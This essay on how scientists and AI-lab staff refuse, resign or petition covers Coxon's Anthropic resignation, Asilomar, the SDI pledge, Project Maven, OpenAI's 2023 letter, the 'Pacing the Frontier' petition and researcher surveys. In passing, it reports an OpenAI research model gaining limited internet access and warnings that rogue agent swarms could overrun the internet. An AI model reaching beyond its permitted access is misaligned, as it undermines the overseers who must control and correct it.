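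Coxon's critics point out that his stay was short and that he did not work on safety. Those are good reasons not to rely on his judgment of how well Anthropic's safety teams work. They matter less for his central claim, that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, because he had spent three years among them at two companies.

### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Coxon's account had fewer than a hundred followers. By September 13, according to paddo, his first post had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the post's earlier audience at more than 100 million people, which is probably too high because one person can account for several views.

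Some of the attention was planned. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Kokotajlo, who had worked with Coxon at OpenAI, had urged him toward the decision on a walk in Berkeley. This did not require a conspiracy, because people who resign with a message often speak to a reporter first.

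The reaction inside Anthropic was more unusual. That night Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science research, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its cognitive oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction but keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that within two days, people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added their own warnings.

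Hubinger and Marks also believed in the danger but stayed, so that belief can't explain why Coxon left. Coxon disagreed with them about what one person could achieve inside the company. Both men led safety research teams, while Coxon was a pretraining researcher who had been there for four months. If all three were trying to lower the risk, Hubinger and Marks had better reasons to think they could do it from inside. They also had more to lose by leaving. We can't tell from their posts which of these mattered more.

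Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, according to paddo. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a day earlier, opened with recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack, two concerns that Coxon had also raised. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reported that he had warned in a blog post that the internet could fall to swarms of rogue agents, perhaps within six months.

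Amodei and Coxon disagreed about the remedy. Coxon thought that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and that no private company should decide to start the final stage of the race. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and his plan let Anthropic set its own pace while outside evaluators watched. Paddo concludes that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing".

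That verdict came five days after the resignation, which was too early to judge. By November Anthropic had taken the steps that Shaya Zarkesh called meaningful sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run. But it had also released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5.2, and sold shares to the public. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, and explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited internet access. Neither company had accepted a ban by early December.

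Governments did no more. President Trump said that a capable president was enough of a guardrail, and China dismissed the warnings as fearmongering. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law. Sanders had been drafting a pause bill before Coxon resigned.

These steps are hard to attribute to Coxon. More than 1,300 lab employees had already asked in July for ways to slow automated AI research, and the summer's hacking incidents had led both companies to pause some of their work. Coxon, Amodei and the two members of Congress may all have been reacting to the same events. His colleagues' public statements are easier to attribute to him, because several were replies to him and came within hours.

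### When leaving informs the public

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman asked how members of an organisation respond when it gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or object, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, which leaves fewer people who will complain. But objections carry more weight when managers know that the person objecting might leave.

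Resigning can weaken dissent. Suppose a company's nine-member release committee can delay a model if at least four members object, and exactly four are worried. If one of them resigns and the company replaces her with somebody who isn't worried, the other three can no longer delay the model. Her resignation helps only if it produces enough outside pressure to make up for her lost vote.

Whether to stay or resign also depends on how soon the important decision will be made. Suppose a worried researcher who keeps objecting has a 3 percent chance each month of changing that decision, while a public resignation would have a 20 percent chance. If the decision is a year away, objecting gives her about a 31 percent chance, so she should stay. With only three months left, that chance falls to about 9 percent, and resigning is better. People who expect very powerful AI soon therefore have more reason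 to leave than colleagues who share their values but expect it later.

She could also object for a while and resign just before the decision, provided outsiders still had time to act on her warning. But she might keep putting off her resignation and never leave. Hirschman noticed this among officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts. He argued that when an organisation can do great public harm, its members become more convinced over time that they must stay to prevent something worse, so leaving gets harder as the organisation gets worse.

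Customers can escape a bad product by buying another one, but nobody can escape a nuclear war or a rogue AI system by changing jobs. Hirschman thought that people who cannot escape a harm by leaving would stay longer and, if they did leave, would be more likely to protest from outside. Coxon fits this well, as does Zarkesh, who published his criticism of Anthropic after he left.

What the public learns from a scientist's refusal or resignation depends first on whether the scientist can explain it. Joseph Rotblat could not, so his colleagues at Los Alamos lost a dissenter without hearing his reasons. Rasetti could have explained his refusal but did not publicise it, with much the same effect. Parnas gave reasons that people could check, and Leike compared a specific promise with what his team had received.

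Coxon, by contrast, reported what his colleagues believed. Outsiders could not check this, but Hubinger and Marks confirmed it. Their confirmation was more credible because they still worked at Anthropic and because Hubinger was admitting that his own field had no adequate plan. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, also called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", though reports conflict on whether Benton had quit in August. Coxon says he is not a whistleblower, because he only repeated in public what researchers say in private. His exit was informative largely because it led others to speak up.

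The public learned much less from it about how likely a catastrophe is. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) objects to reports that turned "could kill us all by the end of the decade" into a date. He argues that credible forecasters should state their assumptions and which observations would change their forecast. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate. His agreement with Coxon is good evidence that both are sincere, but they could both be wrong for the same reason, since they heard many of the same arguments from the same people.

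### What the refusers had in common

The most appealing explanations for refusal are that the person had set a condition in advance, had somewhere else to go, or was somewhat of an outsider in the group.

| Person | Condition set in advance | Alternative to the work | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meitner | None known | A poorly supported post in Stockholm | Refugee in a neutral country |
| Rasetti | None known | A professorship, then the study of fossils | Émigré in Canada |
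| Wiener | None before the war work | A tenured professorship | No |
| Parnas | None known | A professorship | Worked in Canada, but a long-time Navy adviser |
| Kokotajlo | Partly: he hoped OpenAI would become more careful | Independent research | No |
| Leike | None known | A similar job at Anthropic | No |
| Sharma | None known | The study of poetry | No |
| Coxon | Partly: he expected governments to step in | OpenAI shares and skills in demand | New to Anthropic, but three years in the industry |

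There is little evidence that scientists who resigned had set conditions for leaving in advance. Kokotajlo and Coxon both had an expectation that failed, but neither is known to have written down beforehand what would count as failure. They may have described it more clearly after deciding to leave. Rotblat, who left once the German threat had gone, is still the clearest example of a scientist who set such a condition.

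Nearly all the scientists who refused or resigned had a decent alternative, but so did most of the people who joined. Fermi had a professorship at Columbia University, and many physicists at Los Alamos could have gone back to teaching. Meitner refused even though her alternative was the worst. A secure job probably makes refusing easier, as it did for Wiener, but it does not distinguish the people who refuse from those who join.

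Outsider status is no better at explaining who refused, because exile could lead a physicist either to refuse or to join. The Manhattan Project had many refugees, including Frisch, Fermi and Hans Bethe, and Victor Weisskopf cited his debt to the country that took him in as a reason to join.

With so few cases, luck alone can produce a pattern. Suppose half of all capable scientists have some trait that has nothing to do with refusing. In a random group of eight, five or more would share it 36 percent of the time. Someone who checks three independent traits like this has a 74 percent chance of finding at least one that most of the group shares. The eight people here are also not a random sample, since they are the ones who left letters, gave interviews or already had a reputation.

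Meitner and Rasetti refused before they had done any work on the bomb, while their respective colleagues, Frisch and Fermi, were already deeply involved when the offers came. It may be easier to decline an invitation than to abandon work, a team and a half-finished problem. If so, the best time to ask scientists to think about their limits is before they accept a job. Two pairs of colleagues are too few to establish this, and Coxon did leave after three years of capability work, though only four months after joining a new team.

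The label "refuser" may also be temporary. Bethe would have been on this list in early 1950, but he began work on the hydrogen bomb a few months later.

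## Collective refusals, pledges and petitions

Most of the scientists who refused alone left a program that continued without them. A group can do more, but only if its members act together, and people who would gladly stop alongside their colleagues often won't stop first.

In his 1978 paper *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a small change in one person's willingness to act can stop almost everyone else from acting. He gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. In his example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts first, the person with threshold 1 follows, and the chain continues until all 100 have acted. If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person acts, although the average threshold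 has barely changed, from 49.5 to 49.51.

An observer would call the first crowd rebellious and the second content, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. The absence of a protest at a laboratory is therefore poor evidence of how many people there would join one. Joseph Rotblat was in effect the person with threshold 0 at Los Alamos, but he had to leave without telling his colleagues why, so nobody could follow his example.

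Researchers have good reasons to wait until many others are willing to stop work before they do so themselves. Someone who stops alone loses a job and a project while the work goes on. If half the staff stop, the employer can't easily dismiss them all, and the work slows down. Each person who stops makes stopping safer and more useful for the next.

Everyone in Granovetter's second crowd would act if they were sure the other 99 would too. An organiser could therefore collect private promises that take effect only when enough people have made them, and all 100 would act without anyone changing their mind. At AI companies, each researcher could promise to leave capability work for a few months if a set share of colleagues at all the frontier labs promised the same. A simpler method, which biologists have used twice, is to recruit signers in private and publish all the names on the same day,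 so that nobody has to go first.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan and telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer worked out a much easier way to splice genes. Many laboratories could copy it, so one scientist's caution was no longer enough to prevent such experiments.

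In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked researchers to think carefully before splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but not to stop.

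No one is known to have broken the pause. It lasted about seven months, until some 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for experiments with greater possible hazards. Researchers would do the riskier experiments in sealed laboratories, using bacteria too weak to survive outside, and would still not do the most dangerous ones.

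Watson had signed the letter but now wanted to end the pause without new rules, and Cohen also had objections. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be liable if somebody fell ill, which seems to have persuaded some of them that having no rules would be worse. A large majority accepted the organisers' draft on the last morning.

The people who stopped were those best able to do the experiments, so hardly anyone could take over from them. They gave up fairly little. Most genetic research went on as before, and in November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. The patents eventually earned more than $200 million in licence fees. Some experiments had to wait longer than seven months because laboratories first had to build the facilities the new rules required.

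During the pause, nobody had the power to punish a violator. But molecular biologists depended on one another for materials, reviews of their papers and grants, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed the laboratory that did it. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research in the United States, issued formal rules, and scientists who broke them could lose their funding.

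Even in this small and cooperative field, the race for a valuable result tempted researchers to cut corners on the rules within a year. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The NIH began relaxing the rules at the end of the decade, as evidence grew that the hazards were smaller than biologists had feared.

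### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria both recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both and spread through people, animals and plants.

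In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They recommended that nobody try to create the bacteria unless strong evidence showed that the danger was not real, and that funders refuse to pay for such attempts. They did not oppose research on single mirror molecules, which can make long-lasting drugs because they are hard for the body's enzymes to break down.

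One of the lead authors, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell with public money and dropped the goal. She and the others who had worked on it gave up a scientific ambition, but the authors thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. No laboratory had to close, no company lost a product, and Adamala could keep building synthetic cells from ordinary molecules.

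Scientists discussed the warning at several meetings in 2025, including one at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium that year. The restraint was still voluntary, and nobody with the power to enforce it had defined exactly which research it covered.

It is hard to decide where to draw the line, because a mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would let chemists make mirror drugs cheaply but would also be a large step toward a mirror cell. Some chemists who work on mirror molecules fear that a broad ban would stop useful research to prevent something nobody is attempting. So far the agreement covers only the final step of making a mirror cell, which no one can do yet. Its first real test will come when a useful intermediate step is within reach.

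### The pledge against Star Wars money

In May 1985 scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge neither to seek nor to accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's missile shield program. The Illinois physicist John Kogut, quoted by Bridger, said that within six months at least 54 percent of the faculty at the country's top 14 physics departments had signed. At Princeton, Berkeley, Caltech, Columbia and several other universities, the share was at least half. By May 1986 the organisers counted about 6,500 signers nationwide. Some 3,700 were professors or senior researchers, and most of the rest were graduate students.

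Counting signatures by department was a good way to reduce reluctance to sign, because a physicist who wondered whether signing would make her look eccentric could see that most of her colleagues had already signed. The organisers also asked for something scientists could do without leaving their jobs.

Some signers gave up more than others. The antinuclear group SANE reported that many of them ordinarily accepted other military money, so they turned down funds they might well have taken. Others, such as theorists with no interest in lasers or missile tracking, gave up nothing because they would never have applied.

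The program kept growing despite the pledge. Congress gave SDI about $1.4 billion for 1985, $2.8 billion for 1986 and more than $3 billion for 1987. Reagan had asked for more, and scientific opposition may have helped hold the sums down, but the pledge's effect can't be separated from that of the technical criticism David Parnas and others were publishing at the same time. Nobody seems to have measured the pledge's effect on recruitment.

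The pledge probably achieved so little for two reasons. First, up to 46 percent of the faculty in the 14 departments Kogut counted had not signed. If the program had needed a tenth of the professors in those departments, the non-signers could have filled the places up to four times over. Second, the program did not depend on these professors. Bridger lists Livermore, Los Alamos, General Electric, General Motors and Lockheed among the main contractors, and cites an estimate that Livermore and Los Alamos alone employed 6 percent of all American physicists.

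A program can evidently go ahead without the approval of most experts if it can pay the others. In a 1986 poll of more than 450 members of the National Academy of Sciences in relevant fields, over 80 percent opposed SDI. John Bardeen, a double Nobel laureate who had resigned from Reagan's science council, thought that few scientists inside or outside the government considered the shield feasible. But he saw "no lack of supporters", because the weapons laboratories would get an exciting project and the aerospace industry a lucrative one.

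The opposition did make it harder for SDI to benefit from the universities' reputations. In 1985 Marvin Goldberger, the president of Caltech, complained that a Pentagon announcement had made his university sound like a major centre of SDI research, when it had one electrical engineer on a six-month computing contract. MIT's president also objected when officials treated research projects there as an endorsement. Bridger doesn't show that the pledge caused these objections, but both presidents had to consider the many signers on their faculties.

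### Google and Project Maven

Google joined Project Maven, the Defense Department's drone-video program, in 2017, but many employees found out only in early 2018. More than 4,000 of them, about 5 percent of the staff, eventually signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They wanted him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

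In June 2018 Google's cloud chief, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out the following March. Days later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms, but did not rule out all military work.

Nine engineers in Google's cloud division also succeeded when they refused to build physically isolated servers, a security feature the company needed to win sensitive government contracts. Managers postponed the feature. A group this small can do this if the work needs their particular skills and they all refuse. Most of the 4,000 people who signed the letter did not work on Maven and could not have stopped it by refusing to work, so they relied on embarrassing the company and on its fear of losing employees.

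Leaving Maven cost Google little at the time. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, although internal emails suggested it might lead to business worth $250 million a year. Google's parent company had taken in more than $110 billion in 2017. Staying would have put a recruiting advantage at risk for a tiny share of revenue.

The Defense Department continued Maven with other companies. Palantir, a data-analysis firm, took a leading part, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for a system that grew out of Maven. The protest changed what Google did but probably had little effect on what the military could do, beyond some delay. It succeeded for employees who wanted no part in the work, but not for those who thought nobody should be doing it.

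In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025, less than seven years after promising not to build weapons, it removed that promise from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika defended the change by citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Engineers had been scarce in 2018, when Google was hiring as fast as it could, but after the mass layoffs of 2023 managers had less reason to fear that people would leave.

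In February 2026 the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse the same uses. The signers had seen the weakness of the Maven protest, and argued that the department was trying to make each company afraid that the others would give in. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department almost immediately and said it contained similar protections, which critics doubted. In April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to turn down classified military work, but Google went ahead.

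### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

The most successful collective threat by employees at an AI company was meant to reinstate a chief executive, not to stop dangerous work. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, employees threatened in a letter to resign and follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and then stepped down. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who as a board member had voted to dismiss Altman. By November 22, Altman was chief executive again and most of the board had left.

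Signing was unusually safe because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised a job to everyone who left. Employees also risked losing money if they didn't sign, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and a company without staff would be worth almost nothing. Once the first people had signed, others didn't need courage to join them, and by the end the few who hadn't signed stood out.

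The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but no practical way to replace 95 percent of the staff within a week. This is good evidence that researchers at a frontier lab can act together very quickly and defeat the people formally in charge, but it doesn't show that they would do so for the sake of safety. In 2023, Microsoft supported the signers, and their demands protected the value of their own shares. A threat to stop capability work would have put them in conflict with Microsoft and endangered that value.

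### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They said governments and companies "may need the option to buy time", so they asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ..."

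The AI staff asked for a way to slow AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Some of the coverage missed this distinction, including *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report published by ABC7, which presented the request as a call for an actual slowdown.

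The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first evening, when it had 1,134 signers. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly a quarter (267) signed anonymously. Later that evening, the researcher Andrew Trask divided slightly higher counts by each company's number of employees on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints his results.

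| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date, and some of the Google signers work in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, so the share at DeepMind is probably lower than 1.9 percent. Not all the signers were researchers; the list includes salespeople and a recruiter. By the next day the total had passed 1,200.

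The list was much stronger among senior leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google's vice president for AI safety. In most petitions employees ask their bosses for something, but here many of the bosses had signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request the same week. ABC7 reported that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

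People with that much authority could slow their own companies down without asking Washington. Their explanation was that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

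It may be a different problem. Suppose two labs each get 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race, and a lab that slows down alone gets 0. If a lab gets 4 for racing while its rival slows down, racing is always better, and a promise to slow down is worthless unless somebody enforces it. If it gets only 2.5, because racing alone toward an uncontrollable AI has little benefit, each lab would rather slow down as long as the other does. Like Granovetter's second crowd, the labs then need only reliable information about each other.

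Some of the signers' comments suggest an assurance problem, and others a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. That makes sense if the labs mainly lack assurance. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition rewards whoever "is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk", which sounds more like a true prisoner's dilemma. His colleague Geoff Penington mentioned a legal obstacle that exists in either case. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so companies might need the government's permission to slow down together.

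Schulman also said he had signed to help establish "common knowledge", which requires each person to know both that a slowdown might be necessary and that the others know it too. Before July, a worried engineer at Google could only guess how many colleagues agreed. Afterwards she could count almost 200 who had signed and read some of their names. But she had learned only that they would sign a statement. Nobody had asked about their thresholds for stopping work, which could be far higher.

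#### What signing cost

The organisers got many signatures partly because they asked for little. thezvi praises the wording because people could sign without believing it was time to slow down or taking a position on extinction. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects advanced AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, called the statement soft. He objected in particular to the phrase "address emerging risks", which readers would take to mean the recent hacking incidents and many signers would take to mean the end of humanity. Soares is right that the phrase hides a disagreement, but a blunter text would probably have lost some of the chief scientists, whose names got the statement noticed.

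Other critics doubted the motives behind it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the language, according to Axios, so this was hardly a staff revolt. Analysts and former government evaluators quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public.

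O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed, answered in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that every signer he knew was sincere. He suspected that people look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signers meant what they said. He and Karpf can both be right, since a company can profit from a warning that its employees believe. But the endorsements limit what the signatures prove, because signing a petition that the chief executive has also signed carries hardly any risk. Even so, 267 people chose to stay anonymous, which suggests that some saw a risk in signing.

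People with very different views of what to do next signed the list. Jacob Coxon resigned six weeks later, while two other signatories, Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith, stayed at Anthropic.

#### What has come of it

By early December 2026, the signers had received considerable agreement but none of the tools they had asked for. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) used the statement's name and proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, which it could take alone. The signers had asked Washington to prepare for the other two.

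Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf. But White reported in mid-September, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, that policymakers around the world were still struggling to find a consensus.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers only vaguely to future laws. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

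The closest thing to an international effort is a hotline that the United States and China can use to report AI incidents to each other. It could build some trust, but it does not let either country check how fast the other is training models, and any agreement on pace would require such checks.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and outlined a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It is unclear how much of this the petition caused, since the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the companies before the petition appeared. The petition probably made it easier for executives to say in public what they had already begun to think, and it gave them a word, "pacing", that sounds milder than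 "pause".

### Demands, substitutes and money

| Case | What the group wanted | Who else could do the work | Who controlled the money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A delay to some experiments | Few laboratories, with leading scientists among the signers | Public funders, who later wrote the rules | The pause held |
| Mirror life, 2024 | No attempt at a distant goal | Few laboratories, none of them close | Mostly public funders and charities | Voluntary restraint, not yet tested |
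| SDI pledge, 1985 | No SDI money for universities | Weapons laboratories, companies and colleagues who had not signed | Congress and the Defense Department | SDI's budget grew |
| Project Maven, 2018 | An end to Google's military AI | Other technology companies | The Defense Department, though Google barely needed its money | Google left, and Maven grew |
| Military AI letters, 2026 | Limits on military uses | Rival AI companies | The Defense Department | New military agreements |
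| OpenAI, 2023 | The chief executive back and the board out | Nobody, at short notice | Microsoft and other investors, who wanted Altman back | The staff won in five days |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Tools for a later slowdown | The large majority of staff, who had not signed | Investors and the companies | Endorsements and a voluntary accord |

Keeping a demand small is not enough to get it met. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for less than anyone else in the table and have achieved little so far, while OpenAI's employees demanded that the company's board resign, and it did. Small demands do attract more signatures, but they help only if somebody fears what the signers might do next.

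The availability of substitutes better explains which refusals worked. Both biology pauses included leading researchers in fields with few competitors, and OpenAI could not have hired another 700 researchers and engineers in a week. Where other people were able and willing to do the work, as with SDI and Maven, the refusers avoided taking part but did not stop the program. The case of the nine Google engineers fits this explanation on a smaller scale.

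No group in these seven cases halted a program that its funder was determined to continue. The NIH supported caution over recombinant DNA, and Microsoft wanted the same outcome as OpenAI's staff. Google's employees did overrule their managers, but on a contract that brought in less than 0.01% of the company's revenue. We can't tell from seven cases whether money or substitutes matter more, because the two tend to go together, since a funder who is determined to have a weapon will also pay to find people to build it.

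Capability work at the frontier labs looks more like SDI than like Asilomar on both counts. Investors have put enormous sums into it, and about 90 percent of Anthropic's staff and an even larger share at other labs had not signed a statement as mild as *Pacing the Frontier*. A stoppage would not need everyone, though, because training a frontier model depends on a fairly small number of people with rare skills. If most of them stopped at several labs at once, their employers could not replace them quickly. The researchers who stopped would need Chinese researchers to join them, or would have to accept that Chinese labs would catch up in the meantime.

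They would also have to act fairly soon, because a lab has less to fear from employees who refuse when AI systems can do more of the research. In 2023 OpenAI was worth almost nothing without its employees. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code.

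## Which findings predict what AI researchers do

About nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign *Pacing the Frontier*, and a list of signatures can't show what those who didn't sign thought. Surveys should help because they also reach people who neither sign anything nor resign. But most surveys of AI researchers have reached mainly university staff and asked what they believe about AI rather than which jobs they would take.

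### Military work

The surveys with questions most like a job offer were about military work. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is based on a survey of people with AI skills at American companies. The researchers emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020, and only 160 replied, a response rate of 4 percent. The main question was whether they generally felt "negative, neutral, or positive" about working on an AI project with Defense Department money. Of the 140 who answered, 38 percent were positive, 39 percent neutral and 24 percent negative.

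The title quotes one respondent on the best reason to take such work and another on the best reason to refuse it. The most convincing reasons for taking it were interesting research and the chance to do good. The most common reasons for refusing it were discomfort with how the department would use the technology and fear of causing harm. People were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield or back-office ones.

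With so few replies, the result depends heavily on who answered. If people who dislike military work were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 14 percent rather than the 24 percent the survey found. If they were half as likely, it would be about 39 percent. Aiken and colleagues tried an invitation that left out national defence, and it made no discernible difference to the response rate, so the topic probably didn't deter many people. The survey is too uncertain for a precise estimate, but it is evidence against the idea, common after the Project Maven protest, that AI engineers in general refused to work with the military. A RAND survey of software engineers published in 2022 also found no unbridgeable divide between engineers and the military, although about a third of its respondents at three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal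 uses of AI.

Respondents who had already worked on Defense Department projects were more positive about them. The work may have changed their minds, as living in Livermore changed how Hugh Gusterson felt about the bomb. Or people who disliked such projects may never have applied. A survey taken at a single point in time can't separate these explanations.

Researchers were much more opposed to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people with papers at two leading AI conferences, and 524 of 3,030 (17 percent) responded. Some 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on such weapons, compared with 20 percent for surveillance tools and 6 percent for military logistics. Some 31 percent said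 they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation decided to work on autonomous weapons, and 25 percent would speak out in the media or online.

The 31 percent combines people who would leave with people who would only threaten to, and saying so in a questionnaire carries no risk. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and few universities are likely to ask their staff to build such weapons. Both surveys describe the years just after Project Maven, before Google dropped its promise not to build weapons and OpenAI made its agreement with the Defense Department.

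### Catastrophic risk

AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, ran the best-known surveys on catastrophic risk. In 2022 it asked researchers how likely it was that people would fail to control advanced AI and thereby cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Half of the 162 respondents put the likelihood at 10 percent or more, and campaigners began to cite the figure as the view of AI researchers in general.

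A critical article, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, puts the response rate for that question at 4 percent, because AI Impacts had contacted 4,271 people. This is too harsh, since AI Impacts put the question to only a random selection of the 738 people who took part. But the answers were evidently very noisy. Another random selection, asked about extinction from AI of any kind, gave a median of 5 percent, even though this can't be less likely than extinction from a loss of control.

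The 2023 survey, which had a median of 5 percent and a much higher mean, was far larger, with 2,778 respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected the survey group's funders, who include backers of effective altruism, of influencing how it framed these questions. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they could see the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are.

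A survey emailed in June and July 2024 to researchers who had recently published AI papers received 4,260 usable responses, a response rate of 7.6 percent. Of the respondents, 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations. In reply to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and lost jobs (7 percent) were each named more often. Only 9 percent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

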